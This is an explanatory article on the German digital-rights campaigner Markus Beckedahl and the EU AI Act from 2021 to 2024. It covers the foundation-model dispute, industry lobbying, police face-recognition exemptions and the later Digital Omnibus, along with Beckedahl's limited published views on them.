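# Markus Beckedahl on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

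## Who Markus Beckedahl is and how the AI Act was made

Markus Beckedahl is a German journalist and campaigner for digital rights, which are civil liberties relating to surveillance, data protection and control over online communication. He founded the news site netzpolitik.org and co-founded re:publica, an annual conference in Berlin on the internet and society. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, known in German as the KI-Verordnung. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Two disputes dominated the last year of negotiations, one over binding rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and the other over exemptions for police and security agencies. By then Beckedahl had spent two decades working on the underlying subjects of corporate power in technology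 and state surveillance.

### Public roles

Beckedahl started netzpolitik.org as a hobby blog in 2002 and led it until July 2022, by which time it had become a professional newsroom. It reports on surveillance, data protection, open-source software and net neutrality. In 2015 the site published internal documents about plans by Germany's domestic intelligence agency to expand its monitoring of social networks. Federal prosecutors then investigated Beckedahl, his colleague Andre Meister and an unknown source for treason. Days after the site made the investigation public, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, forced the federal prosecutor general, Harald Range, into retirement.

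Besides reporting, Beckedahl helped to found Digitale Gesellschaft ("Digital Society") in 2010, an association that campaigns for civil rights and consumer protection in internet policy. Berliner Festspiele's *Markus Beckedahl* (2018), a short biography, lists a seat on the German parliament's study commission on the internet and digital society from 2010 to 2013, and one from 2010 on the Media Council of the broadcasting regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg. The re:publica conference, which first met in April 2007, grew out of netzpolitik.org and another blog, Spreeblick. Beckedahl is now its head of curation, according to *Markus Beckedahl*, a speaker profile from the electronics trade fair IFA Berlin.

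Markus Beckedahl, a co-founder of re:publica, had founded netzpolitik.org and was its editor-in-chief, responsible for what it published, when the Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Fifteen months later he gave up the post, and Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang took over as joint editors. He was still a contributor during the negotiations of 2023 and the votes of 2024, but no longer ran the newsroom.

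In 2025, after the Act had passed, Beckedahl set up the organisation he now speaks for, the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie (Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy). It is a non-profit company with a small team, and he hopes to finance it from donations in the long run. He explained why he founded it in *Jenseits der Plattformlogik* ("Beyond the logic of platforms"), an essay for the media-ethics journal *Communicatio Socialis* (Beckedahl, 2026). He wrote that digital-rights groups rarely manage to explain to ordinary people how technical and political decisions affect them. Journalists could do it, in his view, but many are generalists short of time, and some are too embarrassed to admit what they do not understand. The Zentrum is supposed to give newsrooms quick explanations.

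### His view of platform power

Beckedahl set out his general position in two essays, both published after the Act. *Die Entkernung der Demokratie* ("The hollowing-out of democracy"; Beckedahl, 2025) appeared in the September 2025 issue of the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*. It grew out of a keynote he gave in June 2025 to Netzwerk Recherche, an association of investigative journalists. There he described the change of government in the United States as a kind of putsch, carried out with software instead of tanks, and pointed to Elon Musk's team moving through federal agencies. The *Communicatio Socialis* essay followed in early 2026. It repeats some of the earlier text nearly word for word, including a passage on how fast democratic institutions gave way in the United States, Hungary and Poland, so the two essays are better read as two versions of one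 argument.

That argument begins with ownership. A few companies, some controlled by a single person, run the spaces where people get information and argue, and so influence which topics count as relevant. Beckedahl's example is Twitter, now X, where he had more than 400,000 followers at his peak. He no longer posts there because he thinks Musk has skewed reach and visibility on the platform to serve Musk's own business and political interests. Politicians and journalists each stay on X because the other group is there. He proposes that both stop quoting and embedding posts from X until it loses its importance.

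He is more careful about a more serious charge. In her book *Careless People*, the former Facebook employee Sarah Wynn-Williams describes board-level talk of boosting the far-right party AfD in Germany to get friendlier regulation. Beckedahl reports this as an allegation, then asks how anyone outside the company would know if something like it had already happened. Even if the allegation is false, outsiders cannot check how a platform ranks content, which is enough to support his demand that companies make their filtering algorithms transparent.

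Beckedahl also argues that dependence on American technology companies brings exposure to surveillance by a foreign state. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that American technology companies were cooperating with US intelligence. By Beckedahl's account, Germany was outraged for two weeks, then went back to choosing between Amazon, Microsoft and Google for its cloud services, although the US Cloud Act can oblige those companies and their European subsidiaries to cooperate with American authorities.

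Beckedahl supports European digital law but is disappointed with it. He welcomes the Digital Services Act, which regulates how platforms handle content, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms, as an end to self-regulation that seldom worked. Most of his complaints are about enforcement. Ireland is responsible for many of the big data-protection cases but also earns well from the companies' presence there. The Commission polices the platforms while it negotiates tariffs with Washington, and Beckedahl asks whether it will trade democratic principles for lower duties on cars. He presents this as a risk and does not show that it has happened. The same conflict could affect the AI Act, because the Commission also supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, but Beckedahl does not make this connection.

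He wants more than better enforcement. He wants Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta broken up because he believes they hold near-monopolies in several markets, obstruct competition and endanger democracy. He names no legal route to this in the essay. He is more specific about the alternative he wants alongside these companies, a decentralised network built on open protocols. It could build on the online libraries of Germany's public broadcasters, which already have millions of user accounts and data-protection duties. He explicitly does not want a European Facebook, which he expects would stall in discussion before anyone built it.

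### His statements on the AI Act

Beckedahl's only known comments on the Act are four sentences in his *Communicatio Socialis* essay of early 2026, where he calls it imperfect but better than nothing and objects that politicians are now weakening it. No known article, newsletter, podcast, conference talk, guest column or broadcast interview from 2021 to 2024 has him discussing the Act. One may well exist, since he ran netzpolitik.org until July 2022 and kept contributing to it afterwards. The four sentences were written after two years of further events, so they cannot establish what he thought while the law was under negotiation.

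His old newsroom covered the Act closely. He may agree with what others wrote there or for the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, but their texts are not evidence of his views. In October 2021, while Beckedahl was still editor-in-chief, Fanta, Köver and Dinges devoted a podcast to a European Parliament resolution that took a strikingly clear line on face recognition and predictive policing. The contents list of FIfF (2023), the journal of a German association of computing professionals, credits Leisegang, Chris Köver and Sebastian Meineck with a 2023 article on the six biggest problems in the Act. In the Zentrum's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), a commentary on a speech by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Jasmin Ehbauer and Michael Kolain object that the government's digital summit had hardly any critical voices.

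### What the Act regulates

The AI Act is essentially a product-safety law. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), two American law professors, place it within the EU's "New Legislative Framework", which also covers goods such as toys and machinery. Under that framework, manufacturers must show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. The Act applies this approach to software, and the requirements depend on what the software is for.

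The AI Act bans some uses outright. Employers may not use software that reads the moods of staff from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions that became one of the main disputes.

High-risk systems are the next tier below the bans. The Act classes them as high-risk because of where people use them, and allows them under set duties. For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applications must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible before the product reaches the market. For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside body.

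A third group is subject only to disclosure rules. A shop with a chatbot on its website, for example, has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. All other systems, such as email spam filters, face few new obligations.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on a list of uses, which does not always include the uses that cause harm. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act* (2025), an explainer from a Berlin-based advocacy group, opens with car insurers that use software to charge different premiums to customers with almost identical profiles. The Act's list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but does not mention car insurance.

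General-purpose AI models fit badly into this scheme, because a model that can write a poem or screen a job applicant has no single use to classify. The final law therefore gives them separate rules, graded by computing power, according to *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), a summary by the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme. All providers must document their models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", the category for the most capable ones, must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission's original draft contained no such rules.

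### From proposal to law

The Commission published that draft on 21 April 2021, as CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (2021) recorded. An EU law of this type also needs the consent of the Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Each first works out its own version. The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023 with extensive amendments. The trilogue could then begin, as the legal scholar Peuker noted in *Kompetenzgrenzen der europäischen KI-Regulierung im Bereich der Gefahrenabwehr und Strafverfolgung* (2023).

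A trilogue is a series of closed meetings in which small teams from Parliament, Council and Commission try to merge their three versions of a law into one text. The negotiators usually work from a table that sets the versions side by side, with a fourth column for the compromise. They don't vote in these meetings. For the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache represented Parliament, Carme Artigas of Spain represented the Council, and Commissioner Thierry Breton represented the Commission. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) shows the four of them toasting the result.

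The method is fast, and the public sees little of it. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, objected that secrecy favours lobbyists with the money and contacts to follow the talks, and shuts out the citizens the law will affect. In December 2023, after the deal, Henning published a leaked trilogue document in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* on netzpolitik.org. It set out some of the governments' demands, including wide room for biometric analysis. It was too late for readers to influence the outcome, but they could compare it with the demands.

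The decisive round of negotiations began on 6 December 2023. The negotiators were still talking the next day, and had postponed their press conference several times, when the Science Media Center (2023), which arranges expert briefings for journalists, held one on the negotiations. They reached a political agreement late on 8 December. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry's association, issued a hostile press release the next morning.

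For some weeks, the political agreement on the Act looked fragile. In January 2024 Svenja Hahn, who had followed the file in Parliament for Germany's liberal FDP, attacked the compromise on biometric recognition. There was also concern that Germany, France and Italy, which had resisted binding rules for foundation models in a joint non-paper in November 2023, might block the text in the Council. But the member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February, leaving only editorial changes, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May.

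The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Basic Thinking (2024), a German technology site, remarked that much about the law was still unclear and that its rules would apply only in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026. Before then, Parliament and Council negotiated an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which eases and delays some of the duties. The text of that law, Europäisches Parlament und Rat's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), is dated 18 June 2026. Beckedahl's four sentences appeared about four months earlier, during the negotiations.

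## Industry lobbying and the 2023 fight over foundation models

Beckedahl's only known remark on lobbying over the AI Act is in his *Blätter* essay of September 2025, published more than a year after the law passed. He wrote that the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act came out of one of the biggest lobbying battles in the history of EU lawmaking. He gave no figures and did not say which companies had lobbied on which law. He is not known to have commented on the joint position that Germany, France and Italy took in November 2023 against binding rules for foundation models.

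His two essays make a wider argument about lobbying and self-regulation, but it concerns platforms. He blames an alliance of large technology companies and publishers for defending an opaque advertising system in the name of press freedom. A reader who accepts the wrong cookie on a news site may expose their data to several hundred companies. The system makes money from attention and so rewards outrage, and he thinks the three EU laws leave it largely intact. In *Communicatio Socialis*, Beckedahl also calls for better laws against deepfakes and an end to platforms blocking or downgrading external links.

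Beckedahl had so little faith in self-regulation that he would probably have disliked a code of conduct for model developers. This is an inference, because neither essay discusses foundation models.

### From the Council's draft to Article 28b

The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, and the dispute over how to treat it began before most people had heard of ChatGPT. In a written statement to the German parliament, Muller described early proposals that ranged from excluding general-purpose systems from the Act to giving them a special status.

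The Council took a middle course in its position of 6 December 2022, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position would have extended the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Commission would first have had to adapt those duties in a separate legal act, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Providers could also have avoided the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith. The member states adopted the position unanimously, according to a paper from the Bundestag (2023), although Germany put on record that the text still needed improvement.

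Parliament went much further in June 2023. Article 28b of its version set duties for every provider of a foundation model, regardless of how customers used it. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involving independent experts in the work. They would also have had to examine their training data for bias, document the model for the companies building on it, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

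### The non-paper of November 2023

By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a two-tier compromise, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Spain, which held the Council presidency, was trying to get the other governments to agree. That attempt broke down in early November, when France, Germany and Italy distanced themselves from the Spanish approach. On 17 November Table.Media reported that the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had also written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier rules.

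The three governments circulated their non-paper the next day, a Saturday. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they wanted a code of conduct to govern foundation models in place of rules in the Act itself. Developers would have published "model cards", information sheets on what a model can do, where it fails and how they tested it. The EU would have imposed no sanctions at first, but could have introduced them later if developers broke the code.

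The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", a phrase the German AI Association (2023) repeated in a statement on the dispute. Developers would have had to follow a code, but the law would not have set its contents or punished the first breaches. The Act would still have covered applications. In an example from Fortune (2023), it would have applied to OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not to GPT-4, the model that powered it.

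Germany, France and Italy needed only one more government to block the Act. It had to win the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and the three countries have nearly half the population between them. Table.Media judged on 21 November that statutory rules for foundation models would not win a majority in the Council. Parliament rejected the non-paper too, and its negotiators cancelled a meeting planned for the Monday after the paper's release. With European elections due in June 2024, a long stalemate could have left the EU without any AI law.

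### Regulating uses or models

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French start-up Mistral, made the best case against rules for models in a post on X that November. He argued that the Act should remain a product-safety law and that a language model is closer to a programming language than to a product. Governments ban malware without regulating the programming languages used to write it, such as C. Because harm depends on the use, he argued, a poorly trained diagnostic assistant deserves strict rules and an entertainment app does not.

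Mensch wanted binding law for applications and thought voluntary commitments had little value. He expected the law to affect model developers indirectly. A company selling a medical assistant would have to prove that the product was safe, so it would choose a model whose developer could supply the necessary tests and information.

Another argument concerned industrial policy. Europe had few companies able to build large models, and legal costs weigh more heavily on a start-up than on Google or Microsoft. Rules meant to restrain the largest companies could therefore protect them from competitors. France's hopes rested on Mistral and Germany's on Aleph Alpha, which had money from SAP and Bosch. After the December deal, Bitkom complained more broadly that the rules on generative AI went too far, interfered deeply with the technology and would hold European companies back.

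One weakness in Mensch's comparison is that programmers can inspect and correct the code they write in C, while a company that builds on a closed model cannot see its training data or repair its faults. The Verfassungsblog article of December 2023 objected that the non-paper would shift compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of downstream users, including public agencies and small businesses. A bias or security gap in one model could also spread to every application built on it. Mensch answered that customers would demand better models, but that depends on their bargaining power, and a small clinic buying from OpenAI has very little.

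The cost argument was weaker than it sounded, at least for large developers. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that compliance would add roughly 1% to the cost of developing a large model. That would be about €500,000 for a model that costs €50 million to develop. The share is likely to be higher for cheaper models, because the costs of legal advice and documentation do not shrink in proportion. At a Science Media Center briefing (2024), Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, described compliance costs as a hurdle for small firms but not a problem for developers of foundation models.

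Daniel Privitera, head of the Berlin research centre KIRA, took a position between Article 28b and the non-paper. He told Table.Media on 24 November that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. He also thought that letting US developers write their own rules would harm Europe. His proposal would have spared the European start-ups most of the burden without exempting OpenAI.

### The December compromise

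The negotiators agreed on something similar in December, in the same round of talks that decided the exemptions for police. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2023) summarised the result as transparency rules for all providers and stricter rules for models with systemic risk.

Every provider must document its models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

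The dividing line is the presumption of systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens. That works out at about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a twelfth of the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the line, while the models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released by then were well below it. The threshold is only a presumption. A provider can contest it, and the Commission can place a less computationally expensive model in the same category.

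The three governments lost on their main demand, since the duties are in the law, but they got parts of what they wanted. Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) explains that providers can use a code of practice to demonstrate that they comply. The code does not replace the statutory duties. The governments had also asked for a period without sanctions, and they got a limited version of one, because the Commission had no power to fine these providers until August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Fines can then reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

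Parliament gave up more than the word "compromise" suggests. Article 28b would have required every provider of a foundation model to reduce the model's risks, but the final law requires this only for models with systemic risk. The objection about downstream users is therefore still partly valid. Companies that build high-risk applications on smaller models receive documentation from the developer, but they have to manage most of the risk themselves. The law is also complicated for them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates model providers from the companies that fine-tune models, integrate them into products or use them, to work out each one's obligations.

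By July 2025 Aleph Alpha had stopped developing frontier models and was adapting other companies' models for business customers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that it planned to sign the code's chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk. Mistral also signed the code. In the same month it joined more than 45 companies in a letter asking the EU to delay the Act, PYMNTS (2025) reported. Mistral evidently found the code acceptable, but its signature is weak evidence of what compliance costs.

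### Access and influence

Companies had far more access to the people writing the Act than anyone else. In 2023, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day. The imbalance is partly to be expected, because companies have reason to ask for meetings about a law that regulates them, but it meant officials heard much less from academics and civil society.

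The American companies were lobbying well before the November crisis. In February 2023, before Mistral existed, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) accused them of covertly weakening the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) drew on internal documents to argue that the companies were pushing to limit the rules on foundation models with help from large member states.

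Microsoft's German subsidiary declared its work on the Act in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister), in an entry titled *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). It had followed the law at national level in Germany, particularly during the trilogue. One of its aims concerned how the Act divided responsibility between providers of AI systems, their users and providers of foundation models, which was one of the central questions in the dispute. The entry is good evidence of what Microsoft wanted, but it cannot show whether any official changed position as a result.

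Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €97 million in 2021 and €151 million in 2025. Those totals cover every digital law, and there is no separate figure for the AI Act. Beckedahl's description of the fight over three laws as one of the biggest lobbying battles in EU history is plausible, but these figures cannot confirm it.

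The most specific charge, made by Corporate Europe Observatory, is that Mistral and Aleph Alpha swayed the outcome through privileged access to the French and German governments. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder, former French digital minister and close ally of President Emmanuel Macron, handled Mistral's lobbying. The access is well documented, and the governments' position suited both companies. But both governments had their own reasons to protect a domestic AI industry and might have taken the same position without the lobbying. The argument about European independence looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment.

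The final text does not settle the matter either. Industry wanted fewer duties than Article 28b contained, and got them for most models. But the negotiators were already discussing two tiers in October, before the non-paper, and Privitera supported a similar limit out of concern about the risks of AI. Lobbying may well have helped to narrow the rules, but they stayed in the law even though the three governments had asked for them to be left out.

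Research from 2026 suggests that the companies' methods have outlasted the dispute. Von Eynern and Schnock, in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, compare AI lobbying in the United States and the EU and find the same strategy in both, despite their different political systems. Duffy's *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (October 2026) describes a large campaign by technology companies to weaken European data protection, with support from Germany and Ireland. The companies also had the support of national governments in 2023. The outcome of the newer campaign was still open when Duffy wrote.

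## Police and security exemptions, and his judgment of the final law

No known statement by Beckedahl deals with the Act's exemptions for police and intelligence agencies, so his reaction to them in 2021 and any later change of mind are unknown. He has written about police surveillance in Germany, though, and in the *Blätter* essay of September 2025 he asks what would happen if AfD politicians came to power, at least in some of the federal states. They would take over the analysis software from the American company Palantir that police in several states already use, along with the systems that the governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD wants to introduce, including biometric video surveillance.

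If such a government replaced the heads of agencies and ignored the rules, he thinks only data protection would still help, because the damage depends on how much data exists and who has access to it. He does not apply this argument to the AI Act, but it points to a weakness in how the Act limits police face recognition. The Act relies mainly on permits, registers and reports, which work only if officials respect them.

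### Face recognition in the negotiations

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their involvement, by comparing them with a reference database. Face recognition is the best-known form. *Keine Echtzeit-Überwachung durch KI im öffentlichen Raum*, by the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, also lists recognition by movement or body shape. Real-time systems identify people as they pass a camera, while retrospective systems search recordings.

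The Commission's 2021 draft banned the police from identifying people in real time in public places, but not from identifying them retrospectively. According to FIREU Newsletter, a legal bulletin from the Viadrina university in Frankfurt an der Oder, real-time identification meant that the comparison happened without significant delay and the operator could not know beforehand whether the person would be there. The definition therefore excluded airport gates that check travellers against their own passports.

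The draft made three exceptions to the ban. Police could search for victims of crime, including missing children, and could act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They could also look for suspects in any of the 32 types of crime covered by the European arrest warrant, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, immediately complained in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* that the draft left most biometric mass surveillance legal.

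Parliament wanted a much stricter rule. A week before its vote in June 2023, Patrick Breyer, a member for the Pirate Party, said biometric surveillance was the main point of contention. Conservatives were asking for exceptions to the ban, while members of four other groups wanted to outlaw automated behavioural surveillance as well. The conservatives lost, and Parliament's version banned real-time identification in public places for everyone, including the police. The police could have searched recordings only with a court's prior approval, and only to investigate a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

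The governments' demand for more exceptions was one of the two issues that had stalled the talks, according to *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), a report by the American privacy organisation EPIC. In the December deal, Parliament gave up its complete ban on real-time identification in return for a shorter list of crimes and a requirement for prior approval. Parliament announced that police would be able to search recordings only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

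The wording that emerged in January 2024 was looser. The liberal member Svenja Hahn objected that police could now use retrospective face recognition without a court's approval. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, she said this had not been part of the December agreement. Patrick Breyer raised a second discrepancy in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, complaining that the limit to serious crimes had disappeared.

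### What the final articles allow

Article 5 of the Act covers real-time identification by the police, and Article 26 covers their searches of recordings.

| | Real-time identification | Retrospective identification |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Banned in public places, with exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Purposes | Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in 16 types of serious crime | Any search linked to a crime, criminal proceedings, a real threat of a crime or a specific missing person |
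| Approval | From a court or independent authority before use; in emergencies, police must apply within 24 hours | From a court or an administrative authority; police may apply up to 48 hours after starting, and need no approval to identify a suspect for the first time |
| National law | Must expressly permit it | May set stricter limits |

For real-time searches, the crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, although in an emergency they can register it later. If the court or authority refuses approval, the police must stop the search and delete the data. Under both articles, a match alone cannot justify a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

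The Act's text largely supports Hahn's complaint. An administrative authority can approve a search of recordings, as long as a court can review its decision. If a shop camera films a thief, the police can use face recognition to find out the thief's name without asking anyone for approval, provided that objective facts connect the person in the picture with the theft. Breyer was right too, because the crime need not be serious. The Act does prohibit untargeted searches with no link to a crime or a missing person.

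National governments can close these gaps. The Commission confirmed in a statement to the Bundestag that member states may adopt stricter rules for both kinds of identification. Real-time use remains completely banned in any member state that does not pass a law permitting it.

### The case for the exemptions

The governments' best example is a missing child in a large railway station. Officers cannot watch every camera, and searching the recordings the next day may be too late. The same is true of a known terrorist on the way to an attack. In both cases the police are looking for a specific person, for a reason few people would dispute.

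The critics reply that a camera has to scan every passer-by to find that one person, so even a small error rate can cause many false alarms. If 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand, the police get 100 false alarms. If the missing child also walks past and the software recognises the face, one of the 101 alarms is correct. An error rate of one in 100,000 would produce only one false alarm, so the strength of this objection depends on the system. But people would lose their anonymity whatever the error rate, because even perfect software has to scan everyone.

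A second objection was that the Act's wide exceptions invited governments to expand public surveillance. A group of organisations made this argument to the members of the Bundestag in Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief* (2024), sent on the day Parliament adopted the Act, and asked for a national ban. Digitale Gesellschaft, which Beckedahl helped to found, signed the letter, but his name is not on it.

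The letter is similar to his later warning about the AfD. A future government could repeal a ban as easily as it could abuse a permit, but after repealing a ban it would still need time to buy and install the equipment. A ban is therefore more useful than an approval procedure against the danger Beckedahl describes, at least for the first months.

### National security

None of these limits applies to AI systems used exclusively for national security. The Commission's draft had excluded only military systems, but the governments added defence and national security. Article 2 of the final Act excludes all three, whether a public agency or a private contractor does the work.

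Supporters of the national security exemption argue that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Critics worry that governments also decide what counts as national security. The main limit is that the Act exempts AI systems only when they are used "exclusively" for such purposes. If an intelligence agency shares its face recognition software with the police for a robbery investigation, the Act applies to that use.

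The exclusion would also apply if Germany's domestic intelligence agency today used AI, solely to protect national security, for monitoring of the kind that netzpolitik.org exposed in 2015. German constitutional law would still apply.

### Providers who exempt themselves

The other main loophole also covers private companies. In the Commission's draft, any system with a purpose on the high-risk list was automatically high-risk. Article 6 of the final Act lets a provider conclude that its system is on the list but poses no significant risk. This is possible if the system

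- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves work that a person has already finished,
- detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgment, or
- only prepares for an assessment.

For example, a program that sorts job applications by date would probably qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, because it profiles people, and systems that do so always remain high-risk.

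In June 2024, the left-wing magazine Jacobin (2024) criticised the Act for letting developers assess the risk themselves. The Act does allow this, but the provider must put its reasons in writing, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Parliament had wanted providers to notify an authority first and give it three months to object.

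For most systems, the public can use the database to see who has claimed the exemption, but police and migration systems go into a section that the public cannot read. Journalists and campaigners therefore cannot easily check these claims, where a mistake could do the most harm.

### Frankfurt and the German legislation

Hesse soon used the discretion that the Act leaves to member states. It changed its police law in December 2024, and in summer 2025 the police began using real-time face recognition near Frankfurt's main station. This supports the open letter's prediction that governments would use the exceptions. It does not show that the Act caused the surveillance, because state law permits it and the Act adds conditions. It is also not evidence of the political abuse that Beckedahl fears. He is not known to have commented on the project.

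The opposition party Die Linke wants to end such projects. In the Bundestag motion *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues object that the Act does not clearly ban remote biometric identification and that the government's implementing bill adds no limits.

That bill mainly decides which authorities enforce the Act in Germany. The Bundestag scheduled the debate and vote for 11 June 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The bill creates an independent supervisory chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks. At a Science Media Center briefing, one expert thought this might breach EU law, because the Act gives the data-protection authorities a role that the bill withholds from them. The expert also called for proper funding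 of the supervisors. Beckedahl raised a similar concern about enforcement in September 2025, when he wrote that the AI Act already faced problems like those of EU data-protection law, where responsible authorities delay or do nothing.

The federal government also drafted two laws in spring 2026 that would widen police powers by letting investigators compare a face with pictures on the open internet. Supporters can point to the case of Daniela Klette, a fugitive from the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction. The police had looked for her for about thirty years when a journalist found recent photographs of her with a commercial face-search engine in 2023. The police arrested her in February 2024.

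AlgorithmWatch rejects both drafts. In *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) call the powers contrary to EU law and ask the government to withdraw them. One likely conflict is with a ban in Article 5, which Schoebel (2025) quotes in a lecture for the German research network DFN. The ban covers AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Searching billions of pictures quickly requires an index of faces, so the police would have to build such a database or find a supplier that already has one.

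### Beckedahl's verdict and the Digital Omnibus

Beckedahl has judged the finished Act twice, in similar words. In September 2025 he called it "by no means" a perfect law and complained that politicians were weakening it further before it could have any effect. In early 2026 he added that it was better than nothing, but the difference is too small to show a change of mind.

Beckedahl welcomes the law's existence but rejects its later dilution, which he regards as deregulation under the pretext of cutting bureaucracy. He does not say which parts of the original law he finds imperfect. The police exemptions, given his record, and the rules for large models are both obvious candidates.

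He first complained before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk duties until technical standards were available to help companies comply. Schoebel (2026) explained in *Die KI-VO im Omnibus* that the duties for listed uses such as hiring would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards existed, and no later than 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products would have begun twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

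The case for a delay is reasonable, because without standards a small company has to guess what adequate data checks or human oversight look like. But under the proposal, people whom these systems assess, such as job applicants, could have waited 16 months longer than planned for the Act's protection. The delay also affects police work, because the approval rule for searching recordings is one of the high-risk duties.

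In November 2025, shortly before the proposal came out, 127 organisations warned in EDRi's *Die EU muss hart erkämpften Schutz für digitale Menschenrechte bewahren* (2025) that providers would be able to secretly exempt their systems from the high-risk duties, because the Commission planned to drop the registration requirement. Their letter is evidence of the Commission's plan but doesn't cover how Parliament and Council later responded to it.

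Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the deal Parliament and Council reached on 7 May 2026 weakened some rules for industry and postponed others considerably. On 31 July, Bergt (2026) wrote in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* that further parts of the Act would take effect in early August, but that important rules had been postponed.

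Beckedahl was therefore right that the Act was being weakened, and that the high-risk duties were weakened before they took effect. But his complaint is too broad as a description of the whole Act, because the bans and the duties for general-purpose models applied before either essay appeared.

"Deregulation" is also an incomplete description of the Omnibus, because the May deal added a ban on AI applications that create sexualised deepfakes. In both essays, Beckedahl had asked for better protection against deepfakes. He was thinking mainly of fakes that discredit journalists, and many of those are not sexual, so the new ban meets only part of his demand.

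He is not known to have commented on the final Omnibus. Lobbyregister's *Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie* (2026), the July entry for his organisation, lists three legislative projects, none about police use of AI. Two concern public money for decentralised platforms and Germany's dependence on American software. The third seeks changes to German law to protect users from chatbots that flatter them and make them emotionally dependent.
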